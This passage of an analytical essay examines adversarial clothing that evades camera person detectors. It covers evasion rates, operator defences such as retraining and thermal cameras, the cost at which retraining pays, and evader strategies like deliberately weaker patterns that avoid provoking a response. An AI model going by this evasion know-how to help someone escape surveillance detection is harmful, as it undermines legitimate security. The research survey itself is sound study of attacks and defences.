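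An operator could also run two defended detectors side by side and raise an alert when either marks a person. The ensemble outfit evades AT in 64.84% of frames and IDBD in 69.53%. The share of frames in which it evades both can't be higher than the smaller figure, and it can't be lower than

$$64.84 + 69.53 - 100 = 34.37\%.$$

The true figure within these limits depends on whether the two detectors miss the same frames, which we can't tell from the published rates. If they mostly miss different frames, running both would nearly halve the evasion rate, but it would also take more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

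The operator could also replace Faster R-CNN with another detector. The filmed tests didn't cover this, but other clothing studies have tried patterns on detectors they weren't made for. Wang and colleagues report that, in simulation, a pattern computed against YOLOv8 had an evasion rate of 63.2% against the much newer YOLO26 and 97.2% against FCOS. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, filmed an outfit computed against YOLOv3. Its evasion rate was 86.2% against that detector and 62.8% against Deformable DETR, the most resistant of the four others tested. These results are better for the wearer than some earlier tests of patches, in which a change of architecture removed most of the effect.

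Finally, the operator can add a thermal camera. A pattern that is only printed colour has little effect on an image made from heat. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothes designed to work on both kinds of camera at once. When filmed, these evaded combined systems in 71.0% of cases on average. A wearer who already owns an ordinary print would therefore have to replace it, but adding a thermal camera doesn't defeat clothing in general.

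### From frames to people

All these rates are per frame. A wearer who evades detection in about 65% of frames would have only a 1.3% chance of escaping ten independent frames, as in the example of the banned meeting. If the cameras used IDBD instead of AT, the chance would be 2.6%. The order of play therefore hardly matters to someone who has to avoid detection in every frame, because the prospects are poor in all three cases.

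Real frames are not independent, however, and Zhou and colleagues measured how often a wearer gets through a whole clip undetected. They made a patterned shirt, trousers and hat, and filmed people walking in them indoors and outdoors. They recorded 48 clips for each version of the outfit, each about three seconds (180 frames) long. A clip counted as a success only if the detector never marked the person. They used a detection cut-off of 0.3, which makes evasion harder than the 0.5 used in the 2025 study of nine defences.

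Designers usually optimise a pattern for individual frames. Zhou and colleagues optimised theirs over whole walking sequences and gave the most weight to the moments when the detector was most confident. They also simulated how the cloth would move. To measure each element's contribution, they filmed versions of the outfit designed without it.

| Version of the outfit | Frames in which the detector missed the wearer | Clips with no detection at all |
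|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Not computed over whole sequences | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Without the cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Wearers of the complete outfit went undetected in 39.6% of clips, or 19 of 48. If detection in each frame were independent, the chance of going undetected in all 180 frames would have been about one in 400 billion. Misses evidently come in long runs, probably because a wearer who is hard to detect when facing one way stays hard to detect while walking that way.

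The other three versions are a better guide to what the ensemble outfit might achieve. Their frame rates, from 56.6% to 71.3%, lie on either side of 64.84%, and they got past the camera in 2.1% to 12.5% of clips. The comparison is rough because the detector, camera angle and cut-off all differ, but a wearer with a frame rate in this range would probably be detected at least seven times out of eight.

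The average across frames is also an unreliable guide to which garment is better for a person who has to stay undetected. The version without the hat had a worse average than the version computed frame by frame, but it went undetected throughout six clips, compared with only two for the other. With so few clips, this could be chance. A plausible explanation, though, is that a pattern computed frame by frame can have an excellent average and still fail badly at one point in every stride.

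The test conditions favoured this outfit in some ways. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres up and pointed steeply down, so the hat filled much of the view. Taking it off lowered the frame rate by 24 points. The hat would be less prominent to a camera at head height. Three seconds is also a short time to be in view. Someone who crosses a square in nine seconds would have about a 6% chance of escaping throughout if each three-second stretch were independent, and at best 39.6% if success in the first guaranteed success in the others.

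How much a few detected frames harm the wearer depends on the rest of the system. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey of the field by Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), many systems pass detections to a tracker, which links them into a path and can recover a person's identity after a gap. The survey describes five stages of realistic testing: digital images, filmed garments, changes of camera and distance, whole sequences, and combined visible and thermal cameras. Most studies cover only the early stages. The test of nine defences reached the third stage by varying the distance, but it didn't include a tracker or measure results over whole clips.

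A wearer with an evasion rate of 64.84% would be detected in about 63 of 180 frames on average, whether or not the frames are independent. With the complete outfit in the sequence study, the average is about 25. Since 19 of that study's 48 clips had no detections, the other 29 must have averaged about 41 each, and a tracker may need far fewer than that to follow someone across the picture.

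## What happens when the operator trains on the garment itself?

None of the nine defences was trained on pictures of the outfits that Zhang and colleagues filmed. An operator who notices a garment in stored footage can respond more directly by training the detector on images of people wearing it. This is the closest thing the operator has to a best response.

### From footage to a new detector

Suppose a vendor has an hour of video in which its detector misses someone in a patterned shirt. To retrain the detector, the vendor first needs more pictures of the shirt. Staff can buy a copy and walk past cameras in it, at several distances and in different light. They can also digitally paste the print onto people in existing pictures, varying its size, angle and brightness so that the training doesn't depend on a single view. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, pasted square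 patches onto people in the Inria dataset, a standard collection of photographs for testing person detectors. A flat square is a poor imitation of a whole outfit, so researchers who test clothing in simulation usually dress a three-dimensional computer figure in the print and place it in front of photographed backgrounds.

Somebody then has to draw a rectangle around each wearer in the real footage and label it "person", because the old detector misses these people. Pasted pictures don't need this step, since the people in them already have labels.

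The vendor then retrains the detector. The training software compares the detector's output with the labels, a few pictures at a time, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. The training pictures must still include ordinary ones, or the detector may get worse at everything else. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave each object in its training pictures only a 50% chance of carrying a patch. It also varied the patch's position within the object's rectangle, because the network could otherwise infer the rectangle's location from the patch. A shirt sits in much the same place on every wearer, so a carelessly retrained detector might learn to recognize the shirt instead of the person and mark a shirt on a hanger as a person.

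Finally, the vendor tests the new detector on wearers and places that were not in the training pictures, and on people in ordinary clothes. It has to do well on both groups, because a detector that marked everything as a person would also detect everyone wearing the shirt.

### Why a fixed pattern is an easier target

Write $L(\theta,x)$ for the average error of a detector with weights $\theta$ on pictures of people wearing design $x$. An operator who already has the printed design $x_0$ on film needs to find

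$$\min_\theta L(\theta,x_0).$$

Adversarial training has to prepare the detector for a design that somebody computes after seeing it. The problem is then

$$\min_\theta \max_x L(\theta,x).$$

For any weights $\theta$, the error on $x_0$ is at most the error on the worst design. The first minimum therefore can't be larger than the second. Ordinary pictures add the same term to both problems, so the inequality still holds when they are included.

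Training against one known garment is much more practical than training against every possible patch, because the worst patch depends on the network's weights, and every training step changes them. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, explain that an exact solution would require a new search for the worst patch at each step. This is impractical because finding a patch that works on any picture takes a lot of computation. Training on a fixed set of patches, or one that changes only occasionally, takes less, but the network easily overfits and copes only with those patches. That is a serious fault in a defence against future attacks, but it matters much less to an operator dealing with one particular shirt.

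Metzen and colleagues measured such overfitting in software that names the object in a small picture. Their patches covered about 14% of each picture. A standard network was right on 55% of unaltered pictures and on 2% under the strongest attack. They trained another network with a single patch, which they updated as the network learned. That network was right on 41% of pictures when the search for an attacking patch started from random noise, but on only 9% when the search started from a piece of a real photograph.

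Metzen and colleagues got much better results by training with 1,000 patches at once and improving each one by a few steps whenever it was used. The resulting network classified 53% of pictures correctly even under the strongest attack. Using more patches also helped a traffic-light detector, whose mean average precision under attack was 0.27 after training with ten patches and 0.17 after otherwise identical training with one.

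### What training on patches has achieved

Ji and colleagues tested a response close to the operator's on a person detector. They added a "patch" category to the last layer of YOLOv2 and left the other layers unchanged. The new detector, Ad-YOLO, can therefore mark a person and the patch on that person's chest separately.

To get varied training material, they computed patches against an ordinary YOLOv2, retrained it with those patches, computed new ones against the retrained detector and repeated the cycle. This gave them four detectors. They ran five patch searches against each and saved ten patches from every search, 200 in all. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of these and held back 40.

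A patch computed against the ordinary YOLOv2 cut its average precision on people from 88.13% to 33.93%. These are Ad-YOLO's scores on people with patches:

| | Patches used in training | Patches held back |
|---|---|---|
| People from the training pictures | 79.70% | 78.63% |
| New people | 78.70% | 77.82% |

Retraining restored most of the detector's lost performance on known patches worn by new people. Ad-YOLO's average precision was still about eight points lower than on people without patches, perhaps partly because a square on the chest hides some of the body whatever is printed on it. These figures can't be converted into evasion rates, since average precision also reflects false alarms.

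Ad-YOLO lost only about one more point on the held-back patches. But these came from the same process as the training patches, and possibly from the same searches, so the test shows only that the detector can cope with patches much like those it trained on. The test with printed patches is even weaker evidence, because Ji and colleagues report no rates and only show pictures from two scenes in which YOLOv2 misses the wearer and Ad-YOLO doesn't.

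*The Unseen Adversaries* separates known from unknown patches more strictly, but its classifiers have a simpler task, which is to tell whether a picture contains a patch. Each classifier was trained on one of ten patches. Two classifiers using features from VGG16, an older type of network, were right 97% to 100% of the time when tested on the same patch in new pictures from one dataset. On the other nine patches, features from a Vision Transformer worked better. If an operator picks the software that best recognises the current shirt, other software may therefore be better at recognising the next one.

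A change of scene can hurt a patch detector as much as a change of pattern. NAPGuard, one of the nine defences, is a network trained in 2024 to draw rectangles around patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested it with patches computed against YOLOv2 and found an average precision of 99.46% on Inria, the dataset NAPGuard had trained on. On four other datasets, the score was between 42.92% and 58.15%. NAPGuard often drew its rectangles too small or missed the patch completely, especially when objects were small. A detector that a vendor trains only on footage from a shop doorway may have similar trouble with footage from a camera high above a car park.

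### From patches to whole outfits

No published study seems to have retrained a person detector on a full printed outfit and then filmed it again, so the central step of the game has to be inferred from research on patches and face photos. With face photos, retraining lowered the error rate for protected users to that of everyone else.

When Li and colleagues trained a detector only on small square patches, its average precision against two clothing patterns was 1.6% and 0.8%, hardly better than with no defence. Larger patches didn't solve the problem, and in one series of tests, doubling the width of the training patches reduced the score against one of the clothing patterns from 50.8% to 24.6%. The researchers guess that a big, unrestricted pattern obscures so much of the person that the network has too little left to learn from.

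The training method PBCAT avoids this problem by combining two kinds of alteration. It divides a small patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where a change would harm detection most. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture, at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, so that training includes some attack on every part of the body. No clothing pattern appears in the training pictures.

The researchers then compared PBCAT with other defences, all on the Faster R-CNN detector. The table gives average precision in detecting people. AdvTexture is a repeating print, and AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage. A computer-generated figure wore each pattern. They recomputed every pattern against each defended detector.

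| Detector | No pattern | Chest patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ad-YOLO's method | 90.0% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Trained on faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on patches and noise can carry over to clothing the detector wasn't trained on, but this depends a great deal on how the vendor trains, and also on the type of detector. With PBCAT, the single-stage detector FCOS scored 55.1% against AdvTexture and 26.0% against AdvCaT, while the transformer-based DN-DETR scored 16.8% against AdvTexture and 56.8% against AdvCaT.

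These tests are also harder than what a vendor faces with a known garment, because each pattern was made for the detector it was tested on. The closest match to the vendor's situation is a set of four videos from the designers of the two clothing patterns, showing people in the real garments indoors and outdoors. Li and colleagues report that an ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the wearers, while the one trained with PBCAT detected them in most frames, but they give no evasion rates.

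Printing errors and changes of light often weaken a pattern on real cloth, which makes the defender's job easier, so some researchers argue that simulated results are enough. But a defence can also work less well on real footage, as Jedi did against the ensemble outfit.

The ensemble outfit is the interesting case for retraining because none of the nine ready-made defences could defeat it. Its print is fixed, like any other, so training on it should greatly reduce the outfit's success rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

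Studies of thermal cameras give some reason to doubt that training on the garment defeats it. In a simulated test, *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) tried five defences, including adversarial training, against clothes made of insulating material. The best raised the detector's average precision from 12.3% to only 36.8%. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports that adversarial training lowered the evasion rate of its patches by 29%. Zhu and colleagues tested eight defences, including adversarial training, against clothing meant to evade visible and thermal cameras together, and found that the evasion rate stayed at 70% or more under each.

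By contrast, *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) describes a detector trained simply on images of people with random patches over them. It coped with infrared patches of shapes and sizes it had not trained on, and the paper concludes that such attacks are less effective than researchers had believed. Researchers who design attacks or defences tend to report that their own side does better, and they have more reason to perfect their own method than the one they test it against.

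### Everyone else in the picture

A detector retrained on the garment must still find people who aren't wearing it. The published losses in accuracy are mostly small. Ad-YOLO's average precision on people without patches was 86.91%, compared with 88.13% for YOLOv2, and its average over 20 types of object was 72.35%, compared with 73.05%. PBCAT lost 0.8 points on the Inria photographs. But when Li and colleagues rebuilt Ad-YOLO's method on Faster R-CNN, the score on the same photographs fell by more than six points.

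Training on patches sometimes even improves accuracy on pictures without them. The infrared detector trained on random patches became more precise on people without patches, probably because it had learned to use more of the body. The score of Metzen and colleagues' network on unaltered pictures rose from 55% to 59%. Like other artificial variation in training pictures, patches can make a network less dependent on any one detail.

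A vendor can also avoid retraining by leaving the network unchanged and altering the pictures. *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents the defensive frame, one of the nine defences. The frame took five hours to compute on one graphics processor and lowered Faster R-CNN's score on ordinary pictures by only about 0.3 points, but it did badly against the ensemble outfit. Zhang and colleagues briefly describe a later method, by Mao and colleagues (2024), that blends a computed noise image into the whole picture.

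Average scores on ordinary photographs can hide a defense's failure to detect people in loud clothes. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues also dressed their figure in random patterns that were not designed to fool a detector. An undefended Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 88.52% on these figures. Adding SAC reduced it to 48.46%, presumably because SAC misidentified the harmless clothing as a patch and removed much of it, along with the person. The adversarially trained detector scored 93.72%, higher than the undefended one.

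If the operator retrains the detector to label the shirt's wearer "person", it is less likely to mislabel someone in a similar but innocent shirt, because that wearer is a person too. A separate "patch" label is riskier. If guards stop everyone whom the software marks as wearing a patch, they will also stop someone whose floral shirt it has mislabeled.

Whether a small loss of accuracy matters to the operator depends on how many people wear the garment. Let $w$ be the share of passers-by who wear it, $g$ the rise in the detection rate for wearers after retraining and $a$ the fall for everyone else. If the operator minds every missed person equally, retraining reduces the harm from missed people only when $wg > (1-w)a$, which means

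$$w > \frac{a}{a+g}.$$

In an invented example, retraining raises detection of wearers by 60 percentage points and lowers it by one point for everyone else. The new detector then misses fewer people in total only if more than one person in 61 wears the garment. If fewer people wear it, a shop that counts its visitors would be put off retraining. For a prison where missing a wearer is 100 times as bad as missing anyone else, the gain in detecting wearers, $g$, becomes $100g$ in the formula, and one wearer in about 6,000 people is enough to justify retraining.

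### A new pattern for the new detector

Once the vendor has installed weights $\theta_1$ trained on the old design $x_0$, a designer can compute a new design $x_1$ against $\theta_1$. Ji and colleagues in effect went through three such rounds when they prepared their training patches. The last column gives the detector's average precision when people carried a patch made for that same detector.

| Detector | People without patches | New patch made for it |
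|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 88.03% | 33.93% |
| After one retraining | 86.44% | 58.62% |
| After two | 87.45% | 56.38% |
| After three | 87.00% | 61.65% |

The first retraining helped a good deal, and the next two added little. After each retraining, a new patch still lowered the score by 25 to 31 points. Producing a patch took one graphics processor one day, while producing a detector took four processors four days.

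Ad-YOLO seems to do much better, scoring 80.31% against a patch made for it. That result is suspicious because ready-made patches in the earlier test lowered its score further, to 77.82%. Someone with full access to Ad-YOLO could have used one of those, so the search for a special patch probably missed better ones. Li and colleagues' version of the method scored only 39.0% against a new chest patch, barely above the undefended detector's 37.3%. The change to Faster R-CNN may explain some of the difference, but the retest gives little evidence that Ad-YOLO can withstand a designer who studies it.

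Yu and colleagues also retrained Faster R-CNN on pictures of people with one kind of patch, then attacked the retrained detector with three kinds of new patches. Its average precision on the Inria pictures was 50% to 54%. The original detector had scored 39% to 49% against patches made for it, and about 89% on people without patches. Retraining gave some general protection, but a new design could still undo most of the benefit.

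In the nine-defence experiment, the outfit made for the adversarially trained detector also evaded it in about three quarters of frames. PBCAT is harder to beat, but it scored 60.2% and 56.4% against new clothing patterns, so it still makes enough errors for the next designer to exploit.

None of this helps someone who already owns the old garment. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of patch, both computed against an ordinary Faster R-CNN, on a Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT. With that training, average precision rose from 31.7% to 90.9% against one kind and from 54.4% to 86.3% against the other. A patch made for the new detector could still lower it to 77.6%. Only the next buyer can benefit from $x_1$, and only if the designer worked from the operator's detector or one close to it. Patches made for one PBCAT detector reduced the average precision of other PBCAT detectors less than patches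 made specifically for those detectors did.

The owner's remaining hope is that the vendor uses only pictures of $x_1$ in the next round of training. The network might then gradually lose what it had learned about $x_0$, and the old shirt could start to work again. Nobody appears to have tested this with clothing. The vendor can guard against it by keeping the old pictures in the training set, much as Ji and colleagues trained Ad-YOLO on patches from all four of their detectors.

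## When is it worth the operator's while to respond?

A vendor that could retrain its detector on a garment may decide not to, because retraining costs money and the operator loses little by missing a handful of wearers. Responding is worthwhile only when the loss from missing wearers exceeds the cost of the response. This point is the response threshold, and wearers' actions can move it.

### What a response costs

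The table splits an invented total of $200,000 into six parts, for an operator with 500 cameras.

| Item | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the misses | 500 hours of reviewing footage at $40 an hour | $20,000 |
| Labelled images | Garments, filming and drawing rectangles | $15,000 |
| Computing | Several training runs | $5,000 |
| Validation | Tests on new footage of wearers and of everyone else | $40,000 |
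| Extra false alarms | One more per camera each month, taking a guard five minutes | $20,000 a year |
| Updating the cameras | A technician's visit to each, at $200 | $100,000 |

Computing is probably the cheapest item in practice too. Ji and colleagues retrained YOLOv2 in four days on four graphics processors, which would cost about $1,150 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour.

Noticing that clothing is defeating the software can be much harder. In 2026, inspectors found that British police forces often lacked the information to understand how effectively they used face searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A force in that position would be unlikely to notice that its software kept missing one kind of shirt. But publicity can reveal a weakness without any effort by the operator. A cardboard pattern from the Belgian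 university KU Leuven went viral in 2019, and any vendor could have learned about it from YouTube.

A new model may also cost more to run. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began testing face recognition on people in masks, it raised its time limit for extracting facial features from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds so that software could handle both covered and uncovered faces, Biometric Update reported. If a new model needs 50% more computing for every picture, the operator pays for the extra computing for as long as the system runs.

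The closest thing to a real figure for the total cost of responding comes from Hanwang, a Beijing company that adapted its face recognition to masks in early 2020. The company told Reuters, in an interview carried by Malaysiakini, that a team of 20 began work in January and started rolling out the product after a month. Assuming each person cost $10,000 a month, the staff time alone would have come to $200,000. This is only a rough guide to the cost, because masks were probably a harder problem than one shirt and the team was building on ten years of earlier work.

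### A few days or several years

In 2019, Heikki Huttunen, a machine-learning specialist at the University of Tampere in Finland, gave a much lower estimate of the effort. He told Quartz that everything from collecting pictures of the shirts to deploying the retrained model should take "a few days (at most)" (*Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras*).

He may be roughly right about the work in the vendor's laboratory. One person could label 5,000 frames in 42 hours at half a minute per rectangle, and the retraining by Ji and colleagues took four days. Hanwang took a month, which is still short compared with how long a hoodie lasts.

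Operators don't always install the newer software that vendors release. In December 2025, Britain's Police National Database was still using a 2020 version of the vendor Cognitec's software to search faces, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec had updated the product several times since then. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and dropped it in 2025 without ever updating it.

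The British delay is striking because the police already had a reason to act. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the Home Office last changed the search algorithm in 2021. Tests in 2022 found that it produced more false matches for women than for men and that its performance varied between racial groups. The Home Office expected a replacement to be in use in 2026. An independent laboratory had tested the new algorithm by then, but according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government plans to offer it to police forces in 2027, about five years after the tests found the fault.

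*Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, explains some of the delay. Officers still had to test the new service in operation, and the government would evaluate the results before deciding on a rollout. The budget for developing and delivering the national system was £26 million. That covers far more than one retraining, so it can't be used as $K$, the cost of a response, in the calculations below.

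These cases concern searches of face databases, and governments are slow buyers. A shop whose vendor updates its cameras over the internet might get a new detector overnight. But a central database ought to be easier to update than hundreds of scattered cameras, and even there the operators didn't act quickly on a known fault when a replacement was available. Huttunen's figure of a few days is best read as the time a motivated vendor needs to produce a new model, and an installed system can take hundreds of times longer to change.

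### Where the threshold lies

Suppose $n$ people wear a garment past one operator's cameras, $m$ times each per year. Let $d$, which stood for a detector in the earlier formulas, now be the fall in the evasion rate that retraining brings about, and let $L$ be what each recovered detection is worth to the operator. In a year the operator then recovers $nmd$ detections, worth $nmdL$. A response that costs $K$ pays for itself within the year when

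$$n\,m\,d\,L > K, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n > \frac{K}{m\,d\,L}.$$

Suppose that each wearer passes a camera 500 times a year, that retraining lowers the evasion rate from 65% to 5%, and that a recovered detection is worth \$1. Retraining then gains the operator $500 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 300$ dollars a year per wearer. With the invented $K$ of \$200,000, the operator should respond once there are 667 wearers. At that point, missed detections cost the operator about \$217,000 a year, slightly more than $K$ because some misses would continue after retraining.

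The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Wearers needed |
|---|---|
| None | About 667 |
| A detection is worth only $0.10 | About 6,667 |
| The evasion rate falls by only 10 points | About 4,000 |
| The garment stays in fashion for only six months | About 1,333 |
| The software runs on a central server, so no technician visits | About 333 |
| A general update is due anyway, so validation and visits cost nothing extra | About 200 |

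The third row may be the most realistic for many operators. The formula uses the share of passes on which the camera misses the wearer completely. In the filmed tests by Zhou and colleagues, this was far lower than the share of frames in which the camera missed the wearer. An operator who needs just one good frame per visitor therefore loses little to a patterned garment and has little reason to retrain. A shop that measures how long people stand at a shelf has more reason to retrain, because it loses data with every missed frame.

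The last row shows why a garment can stop working without any change in its popularity. A design with 300 wearers doesn't justify spending \$200,000 on a special response, but it does justify adding some pictures to the training set for the next scheduled update.

### One wanted person

A single wearer can make a response worthwhile if the operator values detecting them highly enough. With $n = 1$ and 500 passes a year, the operator should respond when each recovered detection is worth more than \$667. A prison or an intelligence service may well value a detection at more than that.

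For a police force looking for one suspect, however, the first detection may lead to an arrest, after which further detections are worth nothing. Suppose the arrest is worth $V$. If the suspect will pass a camera only once, retraining raises the chance of detection by 60 percentage points, so it pays when $0.6V$ exceeds \$200,000, or $V$ exceeds about \$333,000.

If the suspect will pass ten times, and each pass is independent, the old detector already has a 98.7% chance of catching them at least once. Retraining would add little more than one percentage point, so $V$ would have to be about \$15 million to justify the expense. The police would do better to wait. They could also tell their officers to look out for the shirt, since this costs almost nothing and a loud print is easy to describe.

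### Who does the counting

The model so far treats the operator as one decision-maker, but vendors usually do the retraining and have many customers. A shop with 20 regular wearers among its visitors would never spend \$200,000 to detect them. A vendor with 100 such shops as customers covers 2,000 wearers and develops the new detector only once, so the shops pay for little more than installation.

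Hanwang's chief technical officer, Huang Lei, described such a threshold in *How China built facial recognition for people wearing masks* (2020), a *Financial Times* article reposted by Creative Collaboration. He said the company treats a request as important if "three or five clients" make it. Before the coronavirus was widely known, hospitals in Hubei province had asked for software that could recognise nurses in masks. Asked about identifying masked protesters in Hong Kong, he said the market for it was "too small".

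His second answer is weak evidence, because a company has other reasons to tell a foreign newspaper that it doesn't help the police identify protesters. But together the two answers suggest that a vendor responds to complaints from paying customers, and that wearers matter to it only when they cause such complaints. The vendor could therefore take longer to respond to a garment than the formula predicts, since a customer who hasn't noticed the misses won't ask for a fix, and one who has noticed may wait for someone else to pay for it.

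### How each buyer affects the others

In the example, 666 people can wear the shirt without provoking a response, but the 667th triggers one. The evasion rate then falls from 65% to 5% for everybody. If the other 666 each value a missed detection at \$0.20, they each lose \$60 a year, or about \$40,000 in total. The new buyer has no reason to consider this loss when deciding whether to buy a shirt. Economists call such an effect on other people an externality, and when the effect is harmful, too many people tend to buy.

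The maker wants to sell more copies, which spreads the design cost and lowers the price, but a cheap shirt that many people wear is also more likely to attract a response. If sales are spread over many countries, each operator may encounter too few of the shirts to justify responding, though this helps less if the same vendor supplies all the operators.

People who buy the shirt as a protest add to the problem for people who need it to work. Each protester counts towards $n$, and the publicity they seek makes the misses easier to notice.

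Buying a rarer design is an obvious way out, but it depends on how far retraining carries over from one design to another. Suppose 2,000 wearers divide equally among 20 designs. Training on one design recovers $100 \times 300 = 30{,}000$ dollars' worth of detections from its own wearers, far below $K$. If the new detector works equally well against the other 19 designs, the total is \$600,000, and all 2,000 wearers in effect share a single threshold. For the general case, write $n_j$ for the number of people who wear design $j$ and $d_j$ for the fall in its evasion rate when the operator trains on any one of the designs. The condition becomes

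$$m\,L\sum_j n_j\,d_j > K.$$

Training on one design is worth the operator's while even if the effect carries over only partly to other designs. A drop of just 18 points in their evasion rates is enough. The experiments on patches and clothing found anything from almost complete carry-over to almost none, so the owner of a rare print can't know whether its rarity protects them.

Even if learning one design doesn't help with the others, the operator can train on all 20 together, with one review of the footage, one round of validation and one camera update. If only the cost of labelled images rises with the number of designs, the total cost is \$485,000, still less than the \$600,000 gained. Variety therefore protects wearers only when each design is expensive for the operator to find or learn.

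### Holding back to avoid a response

An evader who can predict the operator's response may do better with a weaker pattern. Suppose that 1,000 people will wear a garment whatever its quality, and that retraining would bring its evasion rate down to 5%. With the other numbers as before, the operator responds when

$$1{,}000 \times 500 \times (e - 0.05) > 200{,}000,$$

which means when the evasion rate $e$ is above 45%. A design that achieves 65% provokes a response and ends up at 5%. A design that achieves 44% is left alone and stays at 44%.

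The stronger design is sometimes the better choice because it works until the operator responds. Over 24 months of wear, it averages more than 44% if the response takes longer than 15.6 months. The weaker design is much better against a vendor who needs a month to respond, but the stronger one is better against the owner of a police database who waits five years to update it.

Economists have studied the same reasoning in entry deterrence, where a firm that already serves a market may keep its price below the most profitable level so that a rival would not recover the fixed cost of entering. The operator's $K$ resembles that fixed cost, and the evader gives up some evasion just as the firm gives up some profit. Judo economics is an even closer parallel. In it, a newcomer deliberately stays small so that a large competitor finds it cheaper to tolerate the newcomer than to fight.

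Such a strategy works only if the other side expects the restraint to last. A rival who thinks the low price is temporary will enter anyway, and an operator who expects a design to become popular may retrain before it does. Printing fixes the pattern but doesn't limit the number of copies, so a maker who wants to reassure the operator must make such a limit believable, perhaps by selling one numbered edition, and then not sell a second even if it would be profitable.

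Individual wearers have no reason to settle for the 44% design. If 999 people wear it, one more person can wear the 65% design without prompting the operator to respond, but if everyone reasons this way, the operator will respond. A maker who controls the whole supply could limit wearers to the weaker design, but only until a competitor offers a stronger print that the operator's next round of training also covers.

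The highest evasion rate a wearer can reach without prompting a response can also drop suddenly, as when a scheduled update reduces $K$ to \$60,000 and the rate falls from 45% to 17%. Someone who faces arrest if one camera detects them gets almost no benefit from a shirt that works 44% of the time. Staying below this rate suits people who mildly dislike being counted, and they are also the people an operator is least likely to spend money on.

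### A test from the pandemic

In early 2020, a large share of the world's population began wearing face masks within a few months. For face recognition, this was like nearly everyone buying an anti-surveillance garment at once. If a million people each pass an operator's cameras 500 times a year, and retraining recovers half of those recognitions, the operator gains 250 million recognitions a year. Even at one cent each, they are worth \$2.5 million, so the model predicts that the operator will respond quickly.

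Operators didn't have to look for the failures either, because users complained about them publicly. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) quotes complaints on Chinese social media from people who could no longer pay with their faces, and from one who couldn't get into their own home because the gate didn't open. Hanwang's cameras had recognised people in masks only half the time. The company claimed 95% accuracy for its new version in laboratory tests, a figure that nobody outside the company seems to have checked. Within weeks, SenseTime, Telpo, Wisesoft and Remark Holdings also announced upgrades for masks, according to Biometric Update's *Hanvon develops facial recognition that works with masks to combat coronavirus*.

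NIST independently tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March 2020 (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*). Each algorithm compared photos of travellers at the US border with photos from their own earlier applications. The researchers added digital masks to the border photos, set each algorithm to accept at most one impostor in 100,000, and counted how often it failed to match two photos of the same person. The most accurate algorithms failed on about 0.3% of uncovered faces and about 5% of faces under the largest masks. Others that did well on uncovered faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces.

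That report appeared in July. In November, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March, bringing the total to 152, excluding retired versions. The new algorithms' median failure rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than that of the old ones. Results varied enormously between developers, as this selection shows. The masks are wide, light blue and of medium height.

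| Developer | Versions compared | Failures with masks | Failures without masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | October 2019, July 2020 | 64.7%, then 5.4% | 1.1%, then 0.5% |
| Fujitsu | February 2020, September 2020 | 50.5%, then 4.3% | 1.8%, then 0.8% |
| iQIYI | June 2019, July 2020 | 28.7%, then 4.5% | 1.3%, then 0.9% |
| Dahua | December 2019, August 2020 | 17.8%, then 6.6% | 0.4%, then 0.3% |
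| Chunghwa Telecom | December 2019, June 2020 | 43.0%, then 32.0% | 1.1%, then 0.8% |
| Expasoft | January 2020, September 2020 | 68.0%, then 64.1% | 5.2%, then 4.9% |

Idemia submitted its new version less than four months after the mid-March dividing line. None of the six developers' software lost accuracy on uncovered faces, so responding to masks didn't have to make it worse for people without them. But when both photos showed masks, most algorithms accepted impostors 10 to 100 times as often as before.

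The best result in this column was a failure rate of 2.4%, from a version that the Chinese company Deepglint had submitted in November 2019. Quartz reported in another article that Panasonic had been selling software since 2018 that could identify people in surgical masks from certain angles. Some operators could therefore have responded by changing supplier, without waiting for a new model. The ready-made detector that defeated the first of the four filmed outfits was also already available.

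It is less clear how quickly the better software reached working cameras. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* notes that a submission doesn't show whether its developer designed it for masks or sells it. Better matching software also can't help when the camera fails to take a photo. In 2020 US government tests with 582 volunteers, described by Defense Daily, the median camera system failed to take any photo of 14% of people in masks, compared with 6% of people without them.

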